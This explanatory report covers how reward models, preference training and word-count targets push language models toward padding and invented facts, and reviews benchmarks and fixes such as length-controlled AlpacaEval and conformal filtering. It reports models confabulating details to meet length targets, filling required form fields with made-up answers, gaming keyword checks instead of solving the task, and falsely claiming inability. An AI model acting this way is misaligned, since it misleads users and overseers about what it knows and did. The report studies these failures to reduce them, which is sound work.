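| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The crowd workers' ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. For the experts, the figure is 31%. Like the experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 rated long answers with major errors below short correct ones, but both models preferred long answers with several minor errors, the kind a model makes when it invents a medal or a date.

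The answers differed in more than length. A correct 100-word answer can contain more useful advice than a correct 50-word one, and the instructions to the AI judges mentioned the level of detail. The crowd workers' ratings were also close together, so many of their choices may have been careless. When Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became much better at penalising errors, but the crowd workers did not improve significantly.

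AI judges' choices are also used as training data. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that two widely used open collections, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, rely on GPT-4-class judges, whereas HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use human raters. A reward model can therefore pick up a judge's verbosity bias even if no person preferred the longer answer.

Some of the preference for length is probably justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and sometimes ask for more detail. The ideal correlation between length and reward may therefore not be zero, so it is hard for developers to know how much of it to remove.

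### Correcting a benchmark for length

Verbosity bias also affects the tests that developers use to compare models. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the model's answers are better than a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a prompt could change the result. The baseline was also GPT-4 Turbo, so the first row of the table compares the model with itself.

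| Model | Win rate when asked to be concise | Win rate when asked for detail | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction uses a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

log-odds of winning = model quality + length effect + effect of the instruction

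The length effect depends on how much longer one answer is than the other, and it levels off for very large differences. Dubois and colleagues estimate all three terms from past judgements, then set the length effect to zero to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

After the correction, AlpacaEval's ranking of models agreed more closely with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Open models with preference training fell furthest, which would make sense if their developers had optimised for AlpacaEval and so for length.

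Neither version of the benchmark checks facts. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena's voters may also focus on surface features, so better agreement with those votes doesn't mean the corrected scores rank more truthful models higher.

### Does preference training add false facts?

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured a model's accuracy before and after preference training. They started with Llama 2 70B, which they had already trained on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The model then wrote several answers to each new instruction and scored how well each answer followed it. The researchers trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

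The team counted correct and incorrect facts in answers to three sets of prompts. One set consists of requests for biographies, and the other two, Alpaca Fact and FAVA, contain more varied requests for information.

| Prompts | Correct and incorrect facts before | Correct and incorrect facts after | Factual precision | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 and 26.8 | 24.6 and 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% | 22% |
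| Alpaca Fact | 16.7 and 29.0 | 22.9 and 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% | 64% |
| FAVA | 21.2 and 25.8 | 28.1 and 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% | 69% |

The number of incorrect facts rose on all three sets, but only the biographies clearly fit the idea that longer answers are padded mostly with inventions. Training added 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 incorrect ones per biography, so about 30% of the net addition was correct. On FAVA, a much larger increase in length added 6.9 correct facts and only one incorrect one per answer. Precision still fell slightly there because it is an average over answers. The model's knowledge of the subject evidently mattered more than the number of words it added.

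Lin and colleagues compared biographies a model wrote before and after preference training. For Marianne McAndrew, who is rarely mentioned, the model wrote a relatively short biography before the training and a detailed one with many errors afterwards. For the better-known Ji Sung, both versions wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. The little-known judge in the running example is closer to McAndrew.

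The researchers attribute the extra errors to a reward that favours long, detailed answers. Their experiment supports this but doesn't isolate length, because they didn't train a comparison model with the same reward without its preference for length. Training on the human-written answers had also come with a larger drop in precision for biographies, from 53.1% to 44.7%, while the average number of facts rose from about 29 to 48.

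A smaller experiment in the same study suggests another cause. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with and without retrieved documents, and was then trained to prefer the versions written with documents. Those versions were more accurate and contained slightly fewer facts, an average of about 34 compared with 36, so the pairs did not reward extra facts. But when the trained model wrote without documents, its precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, and its errors rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. It seems to have learned to state the kind of facts that the documents had supplied, without learning the facts themselves. Training a model to prefer answers with details it doesn't know can therefore cause confabulation, even if raters have no preference for length.

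In 2026, Amatya and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Llama 2 70B. Standard preference training lowered precision on biographies from 53.9% to 51.6%, almost exactly the drop Lin and colleagues had found. But on Alpaca Fact, precision fell slightly, from 44.3% to 43.7%, instead of rising. The team used different reward models because the originals were unreleased, and trained each version only once. The small loss of accuracy on biographies has now appeared twice, but both times in the same model, which is now old, and neither experiment shows how much of the loss comes from length.

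### Do newer reward models penalise verbosity?

Several recent reward models judge concise correct solutions more accurately than verbose ones, which looks like a reversal of the older bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect solution with two correct ones:

| Solution | Average length |
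|---|---|
| Incorrect | 184 words |
| Correct and concise | 171 words |
| Correct and verbose | 477 words |

A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution equally often whether it is concise or verbose. The oldest of the five models, built on DeBERTa, performed at chance when the solutions were of similar length but usually chose the correct one when it was verbose, so it was apparently rewarding length rather than mathematics. Several newer models did the opposite and chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was verbose. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for long answers, a method that can overcorrect.

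This reversal shows that training on preferences doesn't inevitably produce verbosity bias, but it concerns a narrow task. A simple maths problem rarely needs 477 words, so a lower score for the verbose solution is reasonable, as long as a wrong solution doesn't score higher than the verbose one. The same reward models might not penalise a long biography, where extra sentences can add new information.

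Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal representations of verbose solutions and, separately, of concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction representing length. Removing this direction from each representation narrowed the gap both for reward models that favoured verbosity and for those that penalised it, without lowering their accuracy on concise solutions.

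The reward models were more consistently biased against uncertainty. All five scored an answer lower when it began with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", even if the answer was wrong. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A reward model with no preference for length could still discourage the judge's biographer from admitting that no more facts are available.

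### When a penalty shortens answers

Developers can also subtract points for length during training. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and one of the newer reward models from the study by Fein and colleagues. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and repeated the training four times at each setting.

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test that requires answers in the model's own words. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from before training, so the penalty caused the change.

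Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Length is one of several features that raise a reward score, and when length stops raising the score, training strengthens other features that are correlated with it. One possible reason for the overconfidence is that leaving out hedges shortens an answer. The reward model also gave hedged answers lower scores to begin with.

Standard tests can miss this problem because they use a fixed collection of answers. The corrected reward model may show no preference for length on those answers, but a language model trained with it will write different ones, in which other biases may matter more. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score from a fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from one that only moves the bias. They recommend also measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of answers produced by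 optimising for the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found too little reported evidence to establish that any had succeeded.

Like the experiments with false premises, this one shows that shorter answers are not necessarily more accurate. But it used a single small model and short factual questions, so it doesn't show that a length penalty would add false claims to a biography, where fewer words would also leave less room for them.

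### How much needless text do chat models write?

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* measures how much unrequested text chatbots write. Its benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Some are unclear inputs, such as "...", where the model should ask what the user wants. Others ask for a single fact or one line of code. The score is the median number of excess characters for each of these three types of prompt, averaged across the types.

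| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 196.5 | 45.5 | 27.5 | 89.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, padded its answers the least of the 76 models tested. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it answered "Jupiter", whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added the planet's diameter and other comparisons.

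Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to write more, but the correlation was only 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in length, and a trend this weak could easily arise by chance.

GPT-5.2's behaviour on unclear inputs resembles the problem with length targets, because the prompt supplies nothing to write about and the model adds far more text than it does to a factual answer. But YapBench doesn't check whether the added text is true, and the extra facts about Jupiter were correct. The benchmark therefore shows only that padding persists in models from late 2025, and it doesn't test why. Preference training is a plausible cause, but developers may also want their models to explain code or offer help.

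### Why GRPO can favour long wrong answers

Training can lengthen answers even when neither human raters nor a reward model favours longer ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that developers often use for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes several answers to a question, and each one gets a positive or negative signal depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average. The original version of GRPO then divides this signal by the number of tokens in the answer.

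| Answer | Signal | Length | Signal per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong | −1 | 200 tokens | −0.005 |
| Long and wrong | −1 | 1,000 tokens | −0.001 |
| Short and right | +1 | 200 tokens | +0.005 |
| Long and right | +1 | 1,000 tokens | +0.001 |

Training discourages each token of the short wrong answer five times as strongly as each token of the long one. *CAPE* (2025), drawing on an analysis by Liu and colleagues, explains that long incorrect answers therefore receive smaller penalties. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, as when the model never solves the problem, all the training signals are zero, so length has no effect.

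This lighter penalty for long wrong answers may produce something like the tendency of uncertain models to write more, but the penalty is lighter because the calculation divides by length, which developers can change. Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves that division out.

### Is long reasoning a kind of padding?

Much of the text that GRPO lengthens is reasoning, which a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning step can compute a number that the next step uses, while a padded sentence in a biography adds nothing that the reader or the model needs. Many products hide the reasoning or show it separately, so a model can reason at length and still give a short answer. In YapBench, which counts only the final answer where possible, turning on reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's score.

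Growth in total output is therefore a poor measure of padding. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output grew about 2.2-fold a year for models without reasoning and about 5-fold a year for reasoning models.

DatologyAI also compared the effects of ordinary verbosity and reasoning in small models that answer questions about images. Verbosity did not improve accuracy in any of eight groups of tasks. Reasoning beat concise answers in four groups for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only one for models with 4 billion. At the larger size, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens per response and 70.4% accuracy, while DatologyAI's own model averaged about 30 tokens and 69.1%. The company sells the kind of data selection it used to train the concise model. The results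 may not apply to much larger models or harder problems.

Models can also pad answers with needless reasoning. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a 2024 experiment by Chiang and Lee with maths questions whose answers already appeared in the prompt. Models with preference training still wrote out long calculations, which sometimes introduced errors. As the judge, GPT-4 tended to prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one.

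## Which wins when a length or format instruction conflicts with honesty?

If a model can write only 200 true words about a judge, it cannot meet an 800-word target without padding the text or inventing facts. Training often favours meeting the target, partly because a program can check length far more easily than truth. Models do miss very long targets, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with honesty.

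### Five ways to respond

| Response to the 800-word request | Obedience | Truth | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent rulings and awards | Meets the target | False | Harmful if the client publishes it |
| Pad with true generalities | Meets the target | True | Low, since the padding adds nothing about the judge |
| Stop at 200 words without comment | Misses the target | True | Moderate, but the client has to guess why the text is short |
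| Stop at 200 words and explain | Misses the target | True | High if a person reads the explanation |
| Ask what to do | Delays the text | True | High if someone can answer, none in an unattended program |

For a biography of a real person, it is usually best to stop short of the target length and explain why. The client gets a usable text and can then supply more material, lower the target or ask for general background. Asking before writing makes more sense if the answer would change the whole text, for example if the client has an archive of interviews. Padding can hide from the client how little information the model has about the judge, even though each sentence is honest.

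Models can often detect conflicting instructions when asked, but they often don't tell the user that a request can't be satisfied. *ConInstruct* tested this by adding contradictory constraints to instructions, such as asking for an email of exactly five sentences and also at least ten. GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 84.9% when asked whether instructions contained a conflict, compared with 49.4% for random guessing. But when it was just given instructions with one or two conflicts to follow, it answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Of the models tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user most often, in 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% and resolved the conflict itself and said so in 9%.

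The prompt contained both sides of these conflicts. A model with too few facts about a judge has to notice a gap in its own knowledge, which is probably harder. But it might be more willing to mention missing facts than a conflict over sentence counts, because false facts do more harm.

### Training on constraints that a program can check

A program can count words or search for "award" almost instantly and get the same result every time. Checking facts takes far longer and would leave many claims about an obscure judge unresolved. Developers who want a quick training signal therefore have a reason to reward the word count.

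One method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program awards points for each constraint an answer meets, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers often measure the result with IFEval, Zhou and colleagues' test of checkable constraints. Work such as *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it.

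This training can work without teaching a model anything new. *VerIF* (2025) gave two small models either one or 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, and their success rates were over 20% higher with 64. So the models could already write many of the answers that training would make more frequent. Rewarding word count could likewise make confabulation more frequent if a model sometimes reaches 800 words by inventing details, such as an award.

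In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in this way. They used IFEval and IFBench, a set of 58 new constraint types that the model had not seen in training, to measure compliance, and AlpacaEval 2 to measure the general quality of its answers.

| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
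|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on program checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on checks and a preference score | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training on checks alone raised compliance with length constraints from 68.6% to 89.3% and with keyword constraints from 79.3% to 95.4%, but general quality fell by about a third. When GPT-4.1 scored how well the answers dealt with each request, ignoring the constraints, the trained model also scored lower than the original.

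In one example, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer had to be at least 972 words long, use "interview" five times and contain four other keywords, including "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold type and didn't solve the problem.

That answer is pure filler but contains no false claim. Pyatkin and colleagues measured quality, not truth, so their results show that a model can learn to neglect the task to satisfy the constraints, but not that it learns to invent facts. Even without such training, extra constraints can make models fail problems they had solved before, as Qi and colleagues found in their SustainScore tests.

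#### Would a preference score favour the honest answer?

To reduce the problem, Pyatkin and colleagues added a score from a reward model. If V is the reward from the program's checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

V if V ≤ 0

A threshold of 7, roughly the reward model's average score, recovered most of the lost quality but erased much of the gain in compliance.

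The formula works well against lists of repeated keywords, because any reward model should rate them as useless. An invented award is harder to catch. Suppose a program checks that the judge's biography has at least 800 words and includes the keyword "award", and gives one point for each. The reward model's scores in this example are hypothetical.

| Reply | Reward from checks | Reward model's score | Final reward |
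|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a medal and several rulings | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Pads with true generalities | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Gives 200 true words and mentions that it knows of no award | 1 | 8 | 2 |

If the reward comes only from the checks, the invented biography and the padded reply get the same reward, and the honest short reply gets less. Adding the preference score moves the honest reply above the padded one, but the invented biography still ranks first. The honest reply would rank first only if the reward model detected the inventions and scored the biography 7 or lower.

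Even a score of 8 for the honest reply may be too high, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to answers that begin with a hedge. If the reply scored 6, its final reward would be 0.5. A truthful reply that failed both checks would get a reward of zero, however good it was.

### Does learning to follow instructions make a model less faithful?

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a broader trade-off between following instructions and staying faithful to a source. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages, then trained it on general instructions and conversations. They also tried the reverse order, starting with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that other developers had already trained on conversations.

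GPT-4 rated how well each model followed open-ended instructions. A second automated test measured whether the passages supported each model's summaries and full-sentence answers. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B trained on passages | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| The same model after training on instructions | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.43 | 0.79 |
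| Vicuna-7B after training on passages | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna-7B trained on both together | 0.80 | 0.75 |

LLaMA-7B's faithfulness score fell by a third, even though the prompts told the models not to add information beyond the passages. A model that had become better at following instructions should have become more faithful under those prompts.

Instruction training also made the answers longer, so Wu and colleagues checked whether length explained the drop in faithfulness. Faithfulness fell substantially even in answers no longer than the reference answer. It fell further in answers over 100 tokens longer than the reference, so length may have contributed.

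Training on both kinds of data together removed most of the conflict. The researchers then had the model write several answers to each prompt, used automated judges to pick the best, and trained it further on those. With only 2,000 such examples, it reached 0.92 for faithfulness and 0.77 for instruction following. The trade-off therefore seems to come from the choice of training data, at least in models of this size. The faithfulness score may overstate the final model's faithfulness, though, because the same measure helped select its training examples. A model can also score high by copying sentences from the passage.

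The experiment is only indirect evidence about word counts, because its instruction-following score measures how well a model answers requests such as writing a poem or giving advice, not whether it meets a length target. Lin and colleagues' work on biographies is closer to the judge's case. In their experiment, training on human-written answers to instructions lowered factual precision, but they didn't set length targets either.

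### How often do models reach the requested length?

Older models obeyed length instructions poorly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, gave 26 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, targets from 16 to 8,192 words. Some prompts set an exact length, others a maximum or a minimum. For exact lengths, the score depends on the deviation, d, which is the difference between the actual and requested length divided by the requested length:

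score = 100 × e^(5d) if the text is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2d) if the text is too long

The formula penalises short texts more heavily because a user can delete excess words. With an exact target of 800 words, an honest 200-word biography of the judge would score 2.4 out of 100, while a 1,000-word one full of invented details would score 61. A developer who used this score as a training reward would strongly discourage a model from stopping when it runs out of facts.

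For exact lengths, 23 of the 26 models had average scores below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4. No model consistently scored above 40 when the target was 4,096 words or more. Minimum lengths were easier, with average scores of 97.0 for o3-mini and 72.6 for GPT-4o.

#### Falling short is rarely a sign of honesty

A model that stops at 3,000 words may have misjudged how much it has written rather than run out of facts. Zhang and colleagues asked models to report the length of their own answers, and in the examples they present, the models overestimated the length of long answers that were too short. Some models also falsely claimed that they were unable to follow the instruction, so the explanation a model gives for a short text can be untrue.

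Models also fall short of length targets in fiction, where they can't run out of facts. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked several older models for a story with 100 chapters and ran each prompt five times. GPT-4o mini averaged 7 sections and 959 words, about 5% of the requested length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 176 words.

Stopping early can protect accuracy even when a model stops for some other reason, because a text of 600 words instead of 800 has less room for invented awards.

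#### A countdown to the exact length

Better length control would remove that accidental protection. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, achieved such control with a prompt alone. The model writes a number before each word, counting down from the target to one, and stops at zero. Software then removes the numbers. The model doesn't have to track length internally because the count is visible in the text so far.

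The researchers tested the method on passages of 1 to 1,000 words. With an ordinary request for an exact length, GPT-4.1 hit the target 1.9% of the time and missed it by an average of 24%. With the countdown, it hit the target 94.2% of the time. The method didn't suit every model. For instance, o4-mini sometimes refused or cut its answer short after the first few numbers.

If the model is about to run short, the prompt also requires it to add "fresh, meaningful prose", and repeated filler doesn't count. That does no harm when the topic is open, as it was in this test, because the model can always find something else to write about. For the judge's biography, the rule would forbid both harmless repetition and stopping early.

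Suppose an ordinary prompt yields 600 words about the judge and the countdown prompt yields the full 800. If the extra 200 words contain 20 claims and 30% of those are false, the biography gains six false claims. This is an inference, since Xie and Lee measured length and general quality but not factual accuracy. The extra words might instead be harmless generalities, which would make the biography duller but not less accurate.

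Requiring an exact length evidently lowers quality even when a model has enough to write about. In a test with more varied instructions, the countdown lowered GPT-4.1's quality score by almost one point. When the model first wrote a free draft and then revised it with the countdown, its score rose from 4.06 to 5.33, but only 66.9% of the answers had exactly the right length.

### When should a model simply obey?

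A designer testing a page layout may need 800 words about a judge and not care whether the judge exists. A novelist may want a fictional judge with several medals. In both cases the task is to invent details, and doing so misleads no one, so a note about the lack of evidence would be a nuisance.

The same request can come from a designer, a novelist or a newspaper. If the prompt names a real judge and gives no sign of fiction, a cautious answer means the designer has to send one more message, but an invented scandal could harm the judge if someone publishes the placeholder by mistake. A short question or a label such as "fictional sample text" would avoid both problems.

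Strict limits can also be essential. Xie and Lee point to headlines and social-media posts, where text of the wrong length may be unusable. But most such limits are maximums, which a model can meet without inventing anything.

The case for following a format instruction is stronger when software processes the output. A broken format can cause an error, but a program that expects five product descriptions and receives four may also match them to the wrong products, or publish the model's apology as part of a product page. An escape value, reserved for missing information, would let the model report the gap and still keep to the format.

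### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's most basic rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. A user's word count therefore outranks a guideline on style.

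The Spec's rule for an instruction that a model cannot fulfil is close to the fourth response in the table above. The model should state the problem and then try to follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it cannot proceed. For the judge's biography, it would write the 200 words it can support, say that it has no more information, and still use any keywords that fit truthfully.

Whether this rule applies to a length target depends on what counts as fulfilling the instruction. Any recent model can write 800 words, so the request is impossible only if "biography" implies that the text must be true. A model that treats length and truth as separate requirements could meet the target with invented details and have nothing to report.

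Other parts of the document support the honest reading. OpenAI lists inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person among the errors its models should try to avoid, and recommends expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm. It also acknowledges that developers often need a precise format, and that a model used through a developer's software can't determine whether a person will see its answer.

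OpenAI's brief original guidance, set out in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included the default behaviours "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". A limit usually means a maximum, so this wording gives little help when an instruction sets a minimum.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. The guidance on premises is relevant to search-optimisation briefs with keywords such as "award-winning judge".

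The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and present tests of how closely models follow it. The gap can be large where a format leaves no room for an explanation. GPT-5.5, released after the October 2025 version of the Spec, invented an answer in every PhantomFill social-media form with required fields, although under the Spec it should have refused.

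## What reduces invented filler, and at what cost?

Someone who wants fewer invented details in the judge's biography can change the request, control how cautiously the model writes, check the draft, or choose a model trained to be more accurate. Most of these remedies make the text shorter or less detailed, so they are hardest to use when a client insists on 800 words.

### Changing the request

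Rewording a brief costs almost nothing. Researchers have tested some of the obvious changes, while others are only sensible inferences from how filler arises.

| Change | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for fewer words | Tested on GPT-4o: biographies were 90.5% accurate at 500 words and 94.5% at 100 | Far fewer true facts |
| Set a maximum or a range instead of a minimum | Inference | The text may not fill the page |
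| Make keywords optional | Inference | The page may lack some search phrases |
| Let the model stop early | Tested, with mixed results | The model may leave out facts it knows |
| Cover more topics in less depth | Tested on GPT-4o: accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points | Less about each topic |
| Add escape values to a form | Tested on 13 models: only two used them reliably | Software must handle missing entries |

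Asking for fewer words leaves some readers worse off. By the figures from Zhao and colleagues, at 15 facts per 100 words, cutting a biography from 500 words to 100 avoids about 6 false facts but loses about 54 true ones. A newspaper that must correct every error might accept that loss, but a student who wants an overview might not.

Zhao and colleagues asked for "around" a certain number of words, so they did not compare minimums with maximums. The case for a maximum is that it lets the model stop at 200 words if it has nothing more to report. A range of 200 to 800 words also allows this, and shows that the client would welcome a longer text if there is enough material. But a very tight maximum can backfire, as the experiments with false premises showed.

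For keywords, a client could write "use these terms where they are accurate, and list any you leave out". The model could then avoid calling the judge "award-winning", and the client would know which phrases were missing.

The effect of telling a model that it may stop seems to depend on the model. Most of the instruction-tuned models that Ivgi and colleagues tested in 2024 invented more when told this. But in Naboulsi's 2026 experiment, models that were told they could admit uncertainty gave fewer citations, and some of those they left out may have been correct.

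For forms, Usman suggests an automatic check that flags every required field with a fixed list of answers and no escape value. This would have caught the forms in which GPT-5.5 always invented a reaction. It would have missed the cases in which six small open models invented an answer every time even though the form offered escape values, so Usman's claim that it would have caught every case of 100% invention is too strong. Developers therefore also need to measure how often their model uses the escape value, as Usman recommends.

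### Letting the user set the level of accuracy

In February 2026, Gong and colleagues introduced Factuality-Controlled Generation, which trains a model to meet an accuracy level set in the prompt. For example, a user asks for a biography and adds, "Output information that you deem 90% confident." The model should then leave out enough doubtful details that at least 90% of its claims are correct.

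No training examples of this kind existed, so the researchers made them from a model's own biographies of 500 people:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote a biography with no instruction about accuracy.
2. GPT-4 split the biography into atomic facts.
3. Mistral-7B judged whether each fact was true or false. The probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence.
4. The researchers removed the least confident facts one at a time until the share that Wikipedia supported reached the target.
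5. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a text, keeping the original wording where it could.

They repeated this for ten targets, from 10% to 100%, skipping any that no remaining set of facts could meet. This gave about 3,700 examples. The examples contain only what Mistral-7B had already written, so they don't teach it to state details it would have to invent.

The team then tested the model on 183 other people, counting a biography as a success if its FActScore reached the target.

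| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about accuracy | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Instruction, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Instruction after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The instruction alone did not help. With training, more biographies met the targets, but more than three quarters still missed each one. The gain over no instruction is much clearer at 100% than at 80%, where it amounts to about five biographies and could easily be chance.

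A user who wants a biography that is at least 80% accurate would do better to ask for 100% accuracy. Asking for 100% produces a biography without errors 23.6% of the time, so it meets the 80% target at least that often, compared with 18.7% when the user asks for 80%. One possible reason is that the model writes much less when asked for 100%, and it is easier to avoid errors when stating only a few safe facts.

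Making the text more accurate also makes it less detailed. At the same level of accuracy, the trained model generally included more facts than the untrained one, but Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap was small. They tested one small model on English biographies. The method also offers little to a user who demands both 100% accuracy and 800 words, because it improves accuracy by cutting text.

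*Only Say What You Know* applies a similar idea to reasoning models. The researchers trained models to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, and then to write the answer from the reliable steps. The labels in the training examples came from VeriScore checks, and GPT-5 rewrote the example answers to remove or tone down anything that came from an unreliable step.

The answers of three Qwen3 models became 56–63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank much less. The F1@K score of the largest model, Qwen3-14B, still rose from 43.5 to 54.7 on biographies. Making the same model refuse whole questions when it was unsure lowered the score to 32.2, so dropping individual claims preserved far more useful material.

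The researchers also switched some of the labels at random. Answers grew longer when they marked unreliable steps as reliable, and shorter when they marked reliable steps as unreliable. In these models, answer length depends partly on how much material seems reliable. A word count instead sets the length before it is clear how much reliable material the model has.

### Removing doubtful claims from a draft

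A client can also leave the request unchanged, check each claim in the draft and remove the unsupported ones. This works with any model, but it can take minutes per response, and automatic checkers such as VeriScore reject many true claims.

Conformal factuality is a way to decide how strict such a filter should be. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold to keep errors below a chosen rate. Their filter gives each claim a confidence score and removes those below the threshold. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 answered the same prompt five more times, and a claim's score depended on how many of those answers supported it, since arbitrary inventions, such as a random date, tend not to recur.

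The threshold comes from calibration data, which are texts that people have already checked and that the researchers hold out for this purpose. Suppose there are nine such biographies. For each one, the researchers note the score of the highest-scoring false claim, because removing everything up to that score would leave only true claims. In order, the nine scores are 0.21, 0.34, 0.40, 0.47, 0.50, 0.52, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.88. With n calibration texts and an acceptable failure rate of α, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where

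k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If the client accepts errors in 20% of texts, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.70. The filter then treats ten claims about the judge as follows:

| Claim | Confidence | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised property law | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Sat on a regional court | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrote a ruling on water rights | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| Joined the court in 1998 | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
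| Left the court in 2011 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| Newspapers covered the ruling | 0.66 | Yes | No |
| Studied at a state university | 0.61 | Yes | No |
| Received a medal in 2004 | 0.55 | No | No |
| Chaired a bar committee | 0.43 | No | No |
| Taught law after retiring | 0.30 | No | No |

The filter removes all three false claims, but also two of the seven true ones. If each claim takes up 20 words, the draft shrinks from 200 words to 100. A different target changes the loss:

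| Target for texts without errors | Threshold | Claims kept | False claims kept | Words left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 8 | 1 | 160 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 3 | 0 | 60 |

The loss in Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment was similar. The filter raised the share of GPT-4's biographies that were free of errors from about a quarter to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it removed only about a quarter of the claims and raised the error-free share by some 15 percentage points. GPT-4 described Luis Guillermo Rivera as a Colombian high jumper, but the filter removed every claim in that biography, and the output only recommended a search engine.

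### What the guarantee covers

An 80% target means that at least 80% of the filtered texts should contain no false claims. This is much stricter than a factual precision of 80%, which allows two false claims in every ten.

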